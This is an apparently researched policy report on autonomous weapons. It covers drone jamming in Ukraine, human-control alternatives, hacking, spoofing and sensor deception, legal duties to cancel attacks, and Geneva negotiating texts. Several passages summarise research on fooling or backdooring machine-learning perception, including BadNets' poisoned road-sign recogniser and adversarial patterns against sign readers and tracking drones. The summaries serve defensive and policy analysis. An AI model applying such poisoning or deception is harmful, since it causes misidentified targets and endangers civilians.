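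Most Ukrainian FPV drones probably fail to reach their targets. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a February 2025 study by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, put the failure rate at 60 to 80 per cent, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the pilots. Jamming is a major cause, but the figure also includes drones lost to pilots' mistakes and technical faults, so the share lost to jamming is lower, probably much lower.

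The best-known figures on terminal guidance come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. She reports that drones steered by hand succeed in about 10 to 20 per cent of attacks and drones with autonomous navigation in about 70 to 80 per cent. Crews using autonomous navigation needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

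These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. Some of the people interviewed sell such systems. A drone counted as successful if it landed within a "reasonable radius"; it did not have to hit a particular point on a tank. CSIS describes the improvement as threefold to fourfold, but a rise from 10 per cent to 70 or 80 per cent would be sevenfold or eightfold. If the RUSI range is more accurate and 20 to 40 per cent of hand-flown drones arrive, the software multiplies the success rate by between about 1.75 and 4. This comparison is rough because the two studies define success differently.

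Even so, the direction of the effect is plausible. Software on board can finish the approach after a jammer or a hill disrupts the signal. The pilot also needs less skill, and the same study reports training times of between 30 minutes and one day, so resistance to jamming explains only part of the gain.

#### Homing on a target and choosing one

The software behind these figures mostly does not choose targets. Recognition software may point out a vehicle to the pilot, from an average of about 1 km away in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. But the software locks on only after the pilot has decided to attack, so such a drone is semi-autonomous under the US directive, and the exclusion in the Geneva elements seems to apply too.

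When Bondar wrote, few drones had even this guidance. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about one for every 200 of the nearly two million drones it built that year. She later estimated that the armed forces wanted such guidance on at least half the drones they bought in 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported, though this doesn't show how many were delivered with it. The article's prediction of "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" looks too high. If the number of drones stayed the same and half of them became three to four times as likely to hit, total hits would rise to between 2 and 2.5 times the old level.

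Weapons that choose their own targets seem to have been much rarer still. CSIS found that systems in Ukraine did not usually find, select and attack targets by themselves, and that people still decided whether to engage. In March 2025 Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" were not in use on the battlefield, at least not yet. Similarly, a June 2025 paper by the Institute for the Study of War described new drones with limited machine learning, for tasks such as locking on to a target and homing in on it, as a step towards drones that rely fully on AI.

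In an article for the Modern War Institute, Corbett makes the stronger claim that Ukraine has already fielded a lethal autonomous drone, but he adds that the drone's full capability is unknown. The public information he cites shows that a weapon can carry software that detects objects, but not that the software chose what to attack.

Reports of attacks without soldiers are also weak evidence of autonomy. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered all the machines remotely.

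These assessments are more than a year old, and practice may have changed. A software update can add target selection, so low numbers in early 2025 are weak evidence about late 2026. In April 2026, Bondar followed her Ukrainian study with one on Russia's efforts, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026).

### "Links will be jammed, so weapons must be autonomous"

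Supporters often cite jamming as a reason for autonomous weapons. In 2018 Atherton wrote in the defence publication C4ISRNET that remotely operated machines would have to work with minimal human control to take part in future wars. Horowitz calls autonomous weapons "increasingly critical" as the United States prepares for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and thinks the war in Ukraine has shown the need for AI-enabled weapons.

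The argument that jamming makes it necessary for weapons to choose their own targets assumes that no other arrangement could leave the choice with a person without unacceptable drawbacks. Supporters rarely state this assumption. They also often use "autonomous" both for software that homes in on a target a person has chosen and for weapons that select their own targets. The higher hit rates in Ukraine are evidence only for the homing software.

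The claim that links will fail also needs qualification, because piloted drones in Ukraine still got through severe jamming in useful numbers. Ukrainian servicemen and analysts reported that Russia was systematically striking supply routes along the entire front with FPV drones and loitering munitions by the winter and spring of 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Both sides could afford heavy losses because the drones were cheap, but an air force could not accept the same loss rate among aircraft that cost millions of dollars each.

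#### Fibre-optic cables

A drone can unwind a thin glass fibre behind it to carry commands and video. Radio noise does not affect the signal in the fibre, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact. This keeps more human control under jamming than any other alternative.

The Kyiv Independent reports that a 50 km spool of fiber-optic cable, once about $300, now costs about $2,500, whereas a complete radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. Russia and Ukraine import most of their cable from China, often from the same suppliers. The price rise hurts Russia more because it has invested heavily in fiber-optic drones, while Ukraine relies on them far less.

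By a rough calculation, a $350 radio drone that succeeds in 10 to 20 per cent of attacks costs between $1,750 and $3,500 per successful attack. If a fibre drone costs the same apart from the spool, it cost $650 at the old spool price and needed to succeed in 19 to 37 per cent of attacks to match the radio drone. At the new price it costs $2,850 and needs to succeed 81 per cent of the time to match a radio drone that succeeds 10 per cent of the time. It cannot match one that succeeds 20 per cent of the time, even if every attack succeeds. The comparison puts fibre at a disadvantage because it assumes a long 50 km spool, and a shorter one would cost less. It also leaves out the value of the crew's time. The same method favours homing software, which would pay for itself at less than $875 per drone if it raised the success rate from 20 to 70 per cent.

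Fibre has physical limits too. The spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries, the cable can snag or snap, and its length limits the drone's range. Corbett mentions pictures of treetops in Ukraine littered with used fibre. A cable is also no use to a fast aircraft hundreds of kilometres from its base. Because the cable can break, a fibre drone still needs a lost-link behaviour.

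#### Resistant radios and relays

A radio can switch rapidly among many frequencies in a sequence the enemy does not know. If it uses 100 channels, the jammer has to spread its power over all of them, with only a hundredth on each. In the earlier example, that would cancel the jammer's hundredfold advantage when the drone was 1 km from the target. The enemy can respond with more power or more jammers. Each side has gained and lost the advantage many times in this way, and the better radios cost more.

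A relay shortens the distance instead. A second drone might fly high above the front and pass on the pilot's commands. If the relay and the jammer are both 1 km from the attacking drone, their signals arrive equally strong. A relay that flies high enough can also send signals over hills. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces can turn an ordinary FPV drone into a relay by adding equipment. But the crew then needs two aircraft for one attack, and the enemy can shoot down the relay or jam its link to the pilot. If several weapons share one relay, they may all lose their link at once.

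#### Low-bandwidth supervision

A person can approve an attack without the continuous video needed to steer a drone by hand. CODE, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed to let groups of drones work together where jamming made remote control impossible. Its developers had to assume a link to the human commander of no more than 50 kilobits per second, about the speed of a 1990s telephone modem. Paul Scharre told Atherton that this might be enough to send a snapshot of a military object every other second.

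Sending less data makes a link harder to jam. If good video needs 5 megabits per second, a transmitter that drops to 50 kilobits per second at the same power can put 100 times as much energy into each bit, so each bit stands out better from the noise. An order to approve or abort needs only a few bits.

However, the supervisor sees much less. At 50 kilobits per second, a picture sent every two seconds can contain about 12.5 kilobytes, enough for a small, blurred photograph. A drone flying at 100 km an hour covers 56 metres between pictures. The supervisor may still be able to recognise a warship, but could easily miss a child behind a truck. The supervisor also depends on software to choose which objects to photograph, and may come to approve whatever it sends.

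These methods work best together. A pilot might use a relay to reach the target area, choose a vehicle from a few still pictures and let homing software finish the attack. If the link fails before the pilot has chosen, the drone returns. Jamming could still defeat some attacks, but it could not make the drone choose its own targets.

#### Where the argument holds

The argument from necessity is strongest when the target moves, nobody can locate it before launch, the distance rules out cables, and the enemy can shoot down or jam relays. Horowitz describes a future uncrewed aircraft that accompanies piloted fighters and has authority to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone. If it loses contact and turns back, the bombers get through. Homing doesn't help because nobody has yet chosen a particular bomber. He thinks autonomy is easier to justify in "cleaner" surroundings like these, where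 software can tell targets apart and few civilians are present.

The argument is much weaker over a town. Distances are usually shorter, so relays and cables are more practical, and a mistaken match is far more likely to kill a civilian. Military need does not make an unlawful attack lawful. If a crew cannot verify a target without a link and the software cannot do so reliably, IHL requires the crew to attack another way or not at all.

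A working link does not protect civilians by itself. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian FPV pilots in southern Ukraine have hit obviously civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari", and that a UN inquiry concluded it amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity. Those pilots could see whom they were attacking. Keeping a person involved in the decision allows restraint and makes it easier to say who is responsible, but that person still has to obey the law.

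US doctrine now includes speed as a related argument for autonomy. Targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 state that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This applies mainly to defence against fast attacks, when a supervisor has no time to react even over a perfect link. When a munition circles above a road for half an hour, a person has time to decide whether it should strike, so jamming is the only argument for making it autonomous.

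## Hacking, spoofing and deception

Jamming stops a weapon from receiving commands. An attacker who can make it accept false commands or false data can do more damage, because the weapon keeps working and may strike something its owner never intended. Nobody can send orders to a weapon that has no receiver, but it can still be hacked in other ways.

Hacking means making a system run instructions or use data that its owner has not authorised. In spoofing, the attacker transmits false signals that the receiver treats as real, which requires no access to the software. In sensor deception, the attacker changes what the weapon's camera, radar or microphone picks up, for example by parking a dummy tank in a field. IHL permits decoys and camouflage as ruses of war.

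### Six ways in

| Way in | Does cutting the link close it? | Can the owner still recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Command link | Yes, if the weapon has no receiver or the receiver is off | The question doesn't arise |
| Software updates and mission loading | Only for updates sent in flight | Harder: nobody can correct a bad file after launch |
| Supply chain | No | Harder: a weapon in flight keeps the flaw until its mission ends |
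| Navigation signals | No, unless the weapon also works without satellites | Harder: the weapon doesn't report its position, so the crew may not notice that it is off course |
| Sensors | No | Harder: nobody can compare the weapon's picture with other reports and stop the strike |
| Physical capture | No, though the weapon holds no keys to a live network | Harder: the owner can't erase or disable it remotely |

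An intruder can take over a weapon through its command link only by sending orders that the receiver accepts as the crew's. Encryption prevents outsiders from reading a signal, while authentication lets a receiver reject orders that lack the right key, and a link can have either one without the other. A weapon that listens for an abort order can still receive a forged one, even if it never transmits. If abort is the only order it accepts, a forger can cancel an attack but not redirect it.

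Every weapon with software connects to another device before launch. Crews load maps, search areas and target profiles by cable or from a memory card, and the computers that prepare those files usually connect to others. The supply chain starts earlier, with the companies that make the chips and cameras, write the recognition software and collect the images used to train it.

A captured weapon can help an enemy deceive or hack others like it. Someone who recovers an unexploded munition can study its target profile and work out what would deceive it. If the munition had a network link, it may also contain keys that help an intruder reach other munitions, a risk that leaving out the link avoids. Exports create a similar risk even without fighting. As Human Rights Watch pointed out when the Pentagon revised its directive in 2023, the United States loses exclusive control over these weapons once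 they leave the country.

### Documented cases

In December 2009, the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had used $26 commercial software to intercept live video from US Predator drones. US forces had found recordings on militants' laptops, and officials acknowledged the problem. The militants could watch the video because it was unencrypted, but the newspaper reported no evidence that they had taken control of a drone or interfered with its flight. The interception shows little about whether they could have sent false commands.

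A less famous case is more relevant to weapons without a link. In October 2011, Wired reported that malware had infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews fly armed drones remotely. The US Air Force confirmed an infection but described it as a nuisance. It said the malware was designed to steal login details, technicians had found it on portable hard drives and a stand-alone support network, and the flight controls were separate. The Air Force had an interest in playing the incident down, but even by its own account, ordinary malware had reached a stand-alone military network. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, also reached computers without an internet connection, probably on a removable drive.

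The most disputed case is Iran's capture of an American RQ-170, an unarmed surveillance aircraft, in December 2011. Iran displayed one that looked largely intact, and the United States admitted losing it. An Iranian engineer quoted anonymously by the Christian Science Monitor said that specialists had jammed the aircraft's communications and then fed it false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its home base. US officials blamed a malfunction, and outside experts doubted that Iran could have forged the encrypted military signals that such an aircraft would normally use. The method of capture therefore remains uncertain. If the engineer's account is true, losing the link did not protect the aircraft, because it then relied on the signals that Iran was forging.

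In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (2014), Andrew Kerns, Daniel Shepard and colleagues show that the basic technique works against a civilian drone. With official permission, they transmitted false signals to a small helicopter drone hovering over a test range in New Mexico. The drone's navigation system wrongly calculated that it was rising, so it descended, and a safety pilot had to take over manually to prevent a crash. The drone used unencrypted civilian signals, so the test does not confirm Iran's story, but it does show how useful a working command link can be when navigation data are false.

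Navigation spoofing has since become routine near several wars. OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in international flight operations, reported in *GPS Spoofing* (2024) that spoofing affected about 300 civil flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. Those figures show that spoofing is widespread, but they cover airliners rather than munitions, and few of these flights were the intended target.

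Ukraine provides more direct evidence. In November 2024, its air force said that Russia had launched 188 drones in one night. It said it had lost track of about half of them, which it attributed to electronic warfare, and that five had flown towards Belarus. Most drones of this kind were flying to coordinates loaded before launch, so there was no link to a pilot for the defenders to cut. The figures come from one side in the war, and the "lost" drones may include decoys, technical failures and drones affected by ordinary jamming. Still, it is hard to explain why drones would turn towards Belarus, a Russian ally, without some interference with their navigation.

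A drone diverted by spoofing still carries its warhead, so it may miss a power station and explode in a village instead. Without a link, its crew could not prevent this.

### How easily people can deceive a sensor

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Ningfei Wang, Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues, 2025), a civilian study of sensor deception, tested commercial cars whose software recognises road signs. It used printed patterns that earlier researchers had designed to hide real signs from the software or make it detect signs that were not there. One kind of attack succeeded every time against one function of one commercial system. The same methods often failed against other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier academic work had suggested.

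The researchers traced part of this difference to memory. Many of the cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attacker must fool the software throughout the car's approach to hide a sign, but only once to create a false one. Suppose a car checks for a sign 20 times and each check is independent. The probability that a pattern that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time will hide it in all 20 checks is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The probability that a pattern that creates a false sign only 10 per cent of the time will succeed at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

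A munition that attacks on the first match is vulnerable to false targets in the same way as those cars. Requiring several matches in a row makes false targets harder to create, but it also makes real tanks easier to hide. For a weapon that nobody can call back, the second design is usually safer for civilians, although it will miss more targets.

*FlyTrap* (2025), by Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues, concerns a task closer to terminal guidance, in which a drone uses a camera to follow a person at a set distance. In tests, when the person opened an umbrella with a specially designed pattern, the tracking software misjudged the distance and the drone flew closer, sometimes close enough for someone to catch it or for it to crash. The method worked on research systems whose software the team knew in detail and, to some extent, on commercial drones whose software it did not know.

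Neither study gives a success rate that can be applied to weapons. The cars and drones observed their targets from short distances at modest speeds, mostly with ordinary cameras. A munition may approach much faster and combine infrared, radar and visual data, so one printed pattern is unlikely to fool all its sensors. But armies have far more money than a university team, more reason to keep trying, and possibly a captured munition to practise on. The studies show that sensor deception can work against commercial products, and that success against one product does not reliably predict success against another.

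Cutting the network link does not prevent this kind of deception, because the false information arrives through the sensors that the weapon needs to find its target. It also removes the chance that an operator will recognise an umbrella or a dummy tank, though that chance may be small when the operator has two seconds and a blurred picture.

### What the link adds and what it takes away

The Pentagon faced this trade-off with the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small munition for finding mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack any object that matched its library. According to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written by the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, LOCAAS passed its tests but never entered service because leaders thought the risk of hitting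 the wrong thing was too high. A data link would have let the munition receive further instructions, but it would also have raised the cost and created "new operational vulnerabilities". Work does not specify these vulnerabilities, which may have included jamming as well as hacking.

The decision on LOCAAS is evidence that the lack of a network link did not make officials feel safe. Work himself opposes a general requirement for live supervision, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of a link.

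A network link reduces total harm only if it prevents more harm than intruders cause through it. Suppose that tampering before launch and deception in flight cause 4 wrong attacks in every 1,000 flights, and that a supervisor with a link would notice and stop half of them. The link then prevents 2 wrong attacks per 1,000 flights, so it reduces the number of wrong attacks if intruders use it to cause fewer than 2. An intruder's attacks might well be more harmful than the others, since an intruder can deliberately aim a weapon at a crowd. If each does five times as much harm, the link reduces total harm only if intruders cause fewer than 0.4 wrong attacks per 1,000 flights.

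These rates are invented, and probably nobody outside the armed forces knows the real ones. The calculation also leaves out ordinary misidentifications. If a good operator catches most of these over a busy road, a small risk of intrusion hardly matters by comparison. The risk matters more if the operator is poor, or over open sea, where there may be almost no misidentifications to catch.

The supervisor may also fail to stop a weapon that has been compromised. An intruder who controls the software could make it transmit normal-looking video or ignore an order to stop. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the abort order a receiver and circuit separate from the computer that selects targets.

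### A flaw planted in every copy

An intruder who takes over one linked drone controls one warhead, and the crew may notice within seconds that the drone no longer responds to their commands. They can then warn other crews, change the keys and ground the other drones. Someone who alters the recognition software at the factory may put the same flaw into 500 munitions, and the owner may not find out until many of them have hit the wrong objects.

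Testing finds accidental flaws much more reliably than deliberate ones. If software fails by accident in 1 per cent of scenes, 300 independent trials have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing the problem. But a saboteur can choose a flaw that appears only under conditions the testers are unlikely to reproduce, and another 3,000 trials may not reveal it. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg demonstrated this with a road-sign recogniser trained on altered images. The recogniser performed well on ordinary test pictures but identified a stop sign bearing a particular sticker as a speed-limit sign. Engineers therefore need to know where the software and its training images came from, as well as how the finished weapon performs.

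Sabotage on this scale has happened before, though not with autonomous weapons. In September 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had bought exploded across Lebanon at almost the same time. Israel had hidden explosives in them before delivery. A radio message set them off, so the attack relied on a communications link. But the buyers could have inspected the pagers only before handing them out, and once the first one exploded, it was too late to recall the others.

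When somebody discovers a software flaw, a radio link helps only with the weapons already launched, because technicians can correct munitions in a depot by cable. The number out of reach of a cable depends on the launch rate and on how long each weapon operates. If an army launches 12 munitions an hour, an average of 2 are in the air at any time if each flies for ten minutes, compared with 864 if each patrols for three days. Lacking a link therefore matters much less for the ten-minute munition, at least if the army does not launch all its munitions at once.

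Linked fleets can also fail together. If one ground station controls 200 drones, or all of them accept the same key, an intruder may gain access to the whole fleet. Separate keys limit that damage. For unnetworked weapons, the nearest equivalent is to load new software onto a small batch first, so that a faulty or compromised update doesn't reach them all.

### What policy requires

In 2019, the parties to the CCW endorsed a guiding principle that states developing or acquiring new autonomous weapons should consider physical security, safeguards "including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", the risk that terrorist groups will acquire the weapons, and the risk of proliferation. The principle is sensibly broad, because it covers stolen weapons and false data as well as intrusions over a network. But a government could consider these risks, as the principle recommends, and still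 field a poorly protected weapon.

The 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required designers to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". In 2023 the department replaced that phrase with a broader one, "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", which also covers someone who alters a target file but never controls the weapon in flight.

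Both versions of the directive require anti-tamper mechanisms that are "appropriate" to the possible consequences. The 2023 version also requires repeated cyber testing and AI that can withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. Its definition of failure includes decoys and infiltration of the supply chain. Scharre (2023) notes a new requirement that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain the technologies and data sources. This should help engineers find a planted flaw if they can also inspect the suppliers' work.

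These duties apply whether or not the weapon has a link. They also apply to semi-autonomous weapons that are exempt from senior review, and waiving that review for urgent military need does not waive the design requirements. However, the directive does not cover mines, which may lie beyond their owner's reach for months.

Before a weapon enters service, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This safeguard carries its own risk, because each update gives a saboteur another chance to introduce a flaw, especially if engineers skip checks to save time.

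The December 2025 draft of the Geneva elements, by the GGE on LAWS, has no clause on hacking, spoofing, cyber security or acquisition by terrorist groups. The nearest provision is against systems that change their own mission parameters without human intervention. Read literally, it does not cover an intruder who breaks in and moves the search area, because the change is then made by a human.

Other clauses still have some effect. Realistic simulations can include spoofed navigation. If a crew knows that an enemy is spoofing signals in an area, it can hardly claim to anticipate where a munition that relies on those signals will strike. The rule on anticipating and limiting effects could therefore forbid the launch, even though it does not mention interference.

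The December draft also asked states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer systems that cannot comply with IHL. On 3 September 2026, the Chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters that was probably a later version of this request. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" and that "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia would have welcomed text on the risks of transfer and diversion, in which weapons reach someone other than the intended user. The adopted elements probably have no cyber-security clause either, since the known changes in that last week were mostly deletions and compromises. The 2019 principle still stands, but neither it nor the adopted elements are binding.

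In August, the ICRC warned that states and non-state groups might acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons designed to attack people, including for criminal or terrorist purposes. The UN human rights office gave a similar warning before the November conference, saying that such weapons could become easier for armed groups and criminal organisations to obtain unless states prohibit them, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

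The lack of a network link makes theft more dangerous in one respect. A thief who takes a remotely piloted drone also needs a compatible control station and the right keys, and the owner may be able to lock the drone remotely. With an unnetworked munition, the thief may need only a target file and a launcher. Designers can require an activation code or make the authorisation expire after a few days, but the munition has to enforce these limits on its own, and a thief with enough time and skill may be able to remove them.

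## Calling off an attack without a link

Leaving out the receiver stops intruders from sending a munition orders, but also stops the crew from calling it back. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Much of Article 57 concerns what attackers do before launch, but this duty continues afterwards.

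Nobody can carry out the duty to cancel an attack once an unnetworked weapon is in flight. One reading is that attackers must keep some means of cancelling, so launching such a weapon may itself breach the duty. The other is that the duty applies only while someone can still cancel the attack.

### Two readings of the duty to cancel

The wording gives the stricter reading some support. The preceding subparagraph addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but this one names nobody, so the duty arguably falls on the attacking side as a whole, including the officers who chose a weapon without a receiver. Article 57 also opens with a general duty of constant care to spare civilians, which Norway invoked early in the final week of the Geneva talks. Norway thought the Chair's draft seemed to treat a judgement made before activation as enough. It accepted that such a judgement would sometimes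 be enough, but said that constant care requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change, according to the UN (2026) transcript. The stricter reading also prevents an army from escaping the duty by building a weapon without a radio.

On the other side, a fact can become apparent only to somebody, and the law doesn't normally oblige people to do the impossible. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to those with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law also allows for impossibility, since it states the rule as a duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend. Artillery shells are lawful even though nobody can recall them either. Finland said in Geneva that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack.

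Taken literally, the stricter reading would outlaw shells, so it can hardly be right. A milder version would require attackers to keep the means to cancel an attack where feasible. Another part of Article 57 already comes close to this by requiring them to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods. Suppose a depot holds two versions of a munition that differ only in the data link, and the target is on a road with civilian traffic. A crew who take the version without a link will struggle to justify the choice if the enemy has no jammers nearby, but they can defend it if jamming would cut the link within a minute or if their transmissions would reveal their position.

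The British reading of the duty to cancel is therefore probably correct, but it protects a careless crew less than it first appears to. The crew might not breach that duty after launch, but they must still justify giving up the chance to cancel.

Russia, China, Britain and France are parties to the Protocol, but several other important military powers are not, including the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye. The ICRC considers the duty to cancel an attack part of customary law, which would also bind states outside the Protocol. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on 4 September that accepting the word "must" in the elements did not mean acknowledging settled rules of customary law. But a government's absence from the Protocol does not reliably indicate its position. Pakistan, for example, argued in Geneva for a stronger ability to act on human judgement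 than several of the parties wanted.

### What "and/or" permits

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS has one clause on stopping a weapon. Under it, states should ensure that a weapon "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" has a built-in mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Because of the "and/or", a built-in mechanism is enough by itself. A state can therefore satisfy the clause with an unnetworked weapon that has no receiver, as long as the weapon carries, for example, a timer that destroys it.

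If the clause had said only "and", a weapon would have needed both timely deactivation and a built-in mechanism. That would have excluded most unnetworked weapons, unless states accepted deactivation by the weapon's own software. Using only "or" would have permitted much the same as the current wording, so the "and" adds little beyond a hint that both would be better.

Grammatically, the words "in a timely manner" modify only deactivation, not the built-in mechanisms. A munition that searches a road for three days and then self-destructs therefore satisfies the clause as written. Any time limit has to come from elsewhere in the draft, chiefly from the request that states restrict how long and over what area a weapon operates.

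The draft also leaves the three mechanisms undefined, but the CCW's Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement on mines and booby traps, defines them. A self-destruction mechanism automatically destroys the munition. A self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable. Self-deactivation also makes it inoperable, but by irreversibly exhausting an essential part, such as a battery.

If the same definitions apply to autonomous weapons, the clause may require very little. A small one-way drone stops flying when its battery is empty, and if its fuse uses the same battery, the munition becomes inoperable. Its makers could call that self-deactivation without having added anything. They could not do so if the fuse has its own power supply, because the drone is then still dangerous on the ground.

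### The clause in the final week

The measures in the December list, including this one, were in paragraph 36 of the July 2026 draft and had moved to paragraph 38 in the Chair's suggestions for the last session. China wanted to reword the deactivation clause, then 38(d), because some small weapons deactivate automatically once disconnected. According to the UN transcript, it proposed that developers should build in "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities" as needed. This would have removed the reference to timeliness and let each state decide whether a weapon needed such capabilities.

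China also wanted to remove duration and geographical scope from the neighbouring clause on limits, leaving only the types of target. It argued that armies can meet the principle of distinction by different means in different battles. Losing those limits might be tolerable for a weapon with a link, but less so for one without, because the two Chinese amendments together would have left the elements with no request for a time limit and only a conditional request for a way to stop an attack.

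Delegations also disagreed about whether the list would bind states that accepted the elements. The ICRC said that all the measures were required, though their details would vary. It added that the clause already contained the word "can", which meant that users must be able to deactivate a weapon but need not always do so. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. Israel called them practical tools and wanted to introduce them with "can include, where appropriate". Bangladesh warned that such wording would make essential safeguards optional. Under Israel's wording, a state could field an unnetworked weapon without a timer and say it had chosen other tools from the list.

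The widest disagreement was over an Irish proposal that people must keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which nobody could exercise over an air-defence system with only seconds to react. Finland also wanted to delete the quoted words. Norway defended a narrower version, in which people must be able to apply their judgement to the weapon at any point where the law requires one. Pakistan distinguished care from the capacity to act on a judgement.

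Norway's version is the most precise, and an unnetworked weapon would have difficulty meeting it. If the law requires a reassessment in the eighth minute of a flight, nobody can act on the result until the weapon comes down. A defender of such weapons would have to argue that the law requires no judgement after launch when nobody can act on it, which is the British reading of Article 57.

The deactivation clause probably survived in the adopted elements as paragraph 36(e). According to the UN (2026) transcript, the Chair said on 3 September that he had split one subparagraph in two, and he did not mention deactivation in his summary of the main changes. The next day, Türkiye cited 36(d) for the rule on mission parameters. That rule had been 38(c) before the split and renumbering, so the deactivation clause would have moved from (d) to (e). Its final wording may differ from December's, and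 China's amendment may have influenced it.

### Rules for mines that nobody can reach

Ukraine told the Group that the measures had parallels going back to the Hague Conventions of 1907. It did not name one, but the closest match for the deactivation clause is Hague Convention VIII, on submarine mines. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines off the Chinese coast. China's delegate told the Hague conference that drifting mines had since killed 500 to 600 of his countrymen, many of them on fishing boats and coastal trading vessels.

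The Convention prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anchored mines may stay live but must become harmless as soon as they break loose. Torpedoes must become harmless if they miss.

Under all three rules, the weapon's own mechanism must make it harmless, because nobody can recall it. The trigger is the passage of time for the drifting mine, a change of place for the anchored one, and a failed attack for the torpedo. Designers could build all three triggers into an unnetworked munition, so that its warhead would become inert after ten minutes, outside a set area, or after a failed dive.

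The one-hour limit itself does not transfer well to fast weapons over inhabited land, where it would be very permissive. A mine in a two-knot current drifts less than 4 km in an hour, but a munition flying at 150 km/h can search along 150 km of road in that time.

Amended Protocol II applies a stricter version of the same idea to remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which aircraft, rockets or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10 per cent of the mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. They must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days. These limits matter mainly for the minority of states that have not since banned anti-personnel mines altogether.

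Suppose an aircraft drops 1,000 of these mines and all of them activate. All 1,000 may be live until day 30. The Protocol allows up to 100 to stay live from then until day 120, when at most one may still work. If 100 mines failed to self-destruct, the back-up therefore has to disable 99 of them. Those 99 still contain explosive, and a clearance team cannot tell by looking which of the 100 is live, so it has to treat every mine as dangerous.

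Self-deactivation, the back-up, is the more robust of the two mechanisms because it only requires a battery to run down, which will happen sooner or later if nobody replaces it. Self-destruction requires a clock, a detonator and a charge to work after weeks in the mud. Designers of unnetworked weapons could likewise use a fuse that needs continuous power to stay armed.

### How often the mechanisms fail

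In January 2020, a Pentagon official said there was a six in a million chance that a US mine would still be active after its set period. At that rate, an average of 0.006 out of every 1,000 mines would still be active.

Field experience has been less reassuring. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that American forces had used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, and that a contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait had reported finding nearly 2,000 of them unexploded. That is about 1.7 per cent of the total, even if no others remained anywhere. The finding suggests that self-destruction fails far more often than six times in a million. It doesn't disprove the official figure for *active* mines, because some of those found may never have armed and the batteries of the rest had probably run down.

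Cluster munitions provide a second comparison. The M85, an Israeli-designed submunition with a self-destruct fuse, had failure rates of around 1 per cent in tests. Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined strike sites in Lebanon after the 2006 war for Norwegian People's Aid and concluded that about 10 per cent had failed. Drones differ from submunitions, and a modern electronic timer may be much more reliable, but the difference between the test and wartime results is a good reason to distrust a low failure rate measured only on a test range.

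The December draft sets no maximum failure rate. If an army launches 500 munitions and the timers on 2 per cent of them fail, ten will keep searching until they find something or run out of power. If the future instrument becomes a binding protocol, drafters could include a maximum rate, as they did for mines.

### A column that surrenders after five minutes

A crew launches a munition at an enemy column of armoured vehicles. Five minutes later, the vehicles stop and the soldiers climb out with a white flag. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I and customary law now forbid attacking them, because they have clearly expressed an intention to surrender. The munition has not yet struck. If it is still searching, in this example it has a 10 per cent chance of finding and hitting the column in each further minute, and enough fuel for an hour in total.

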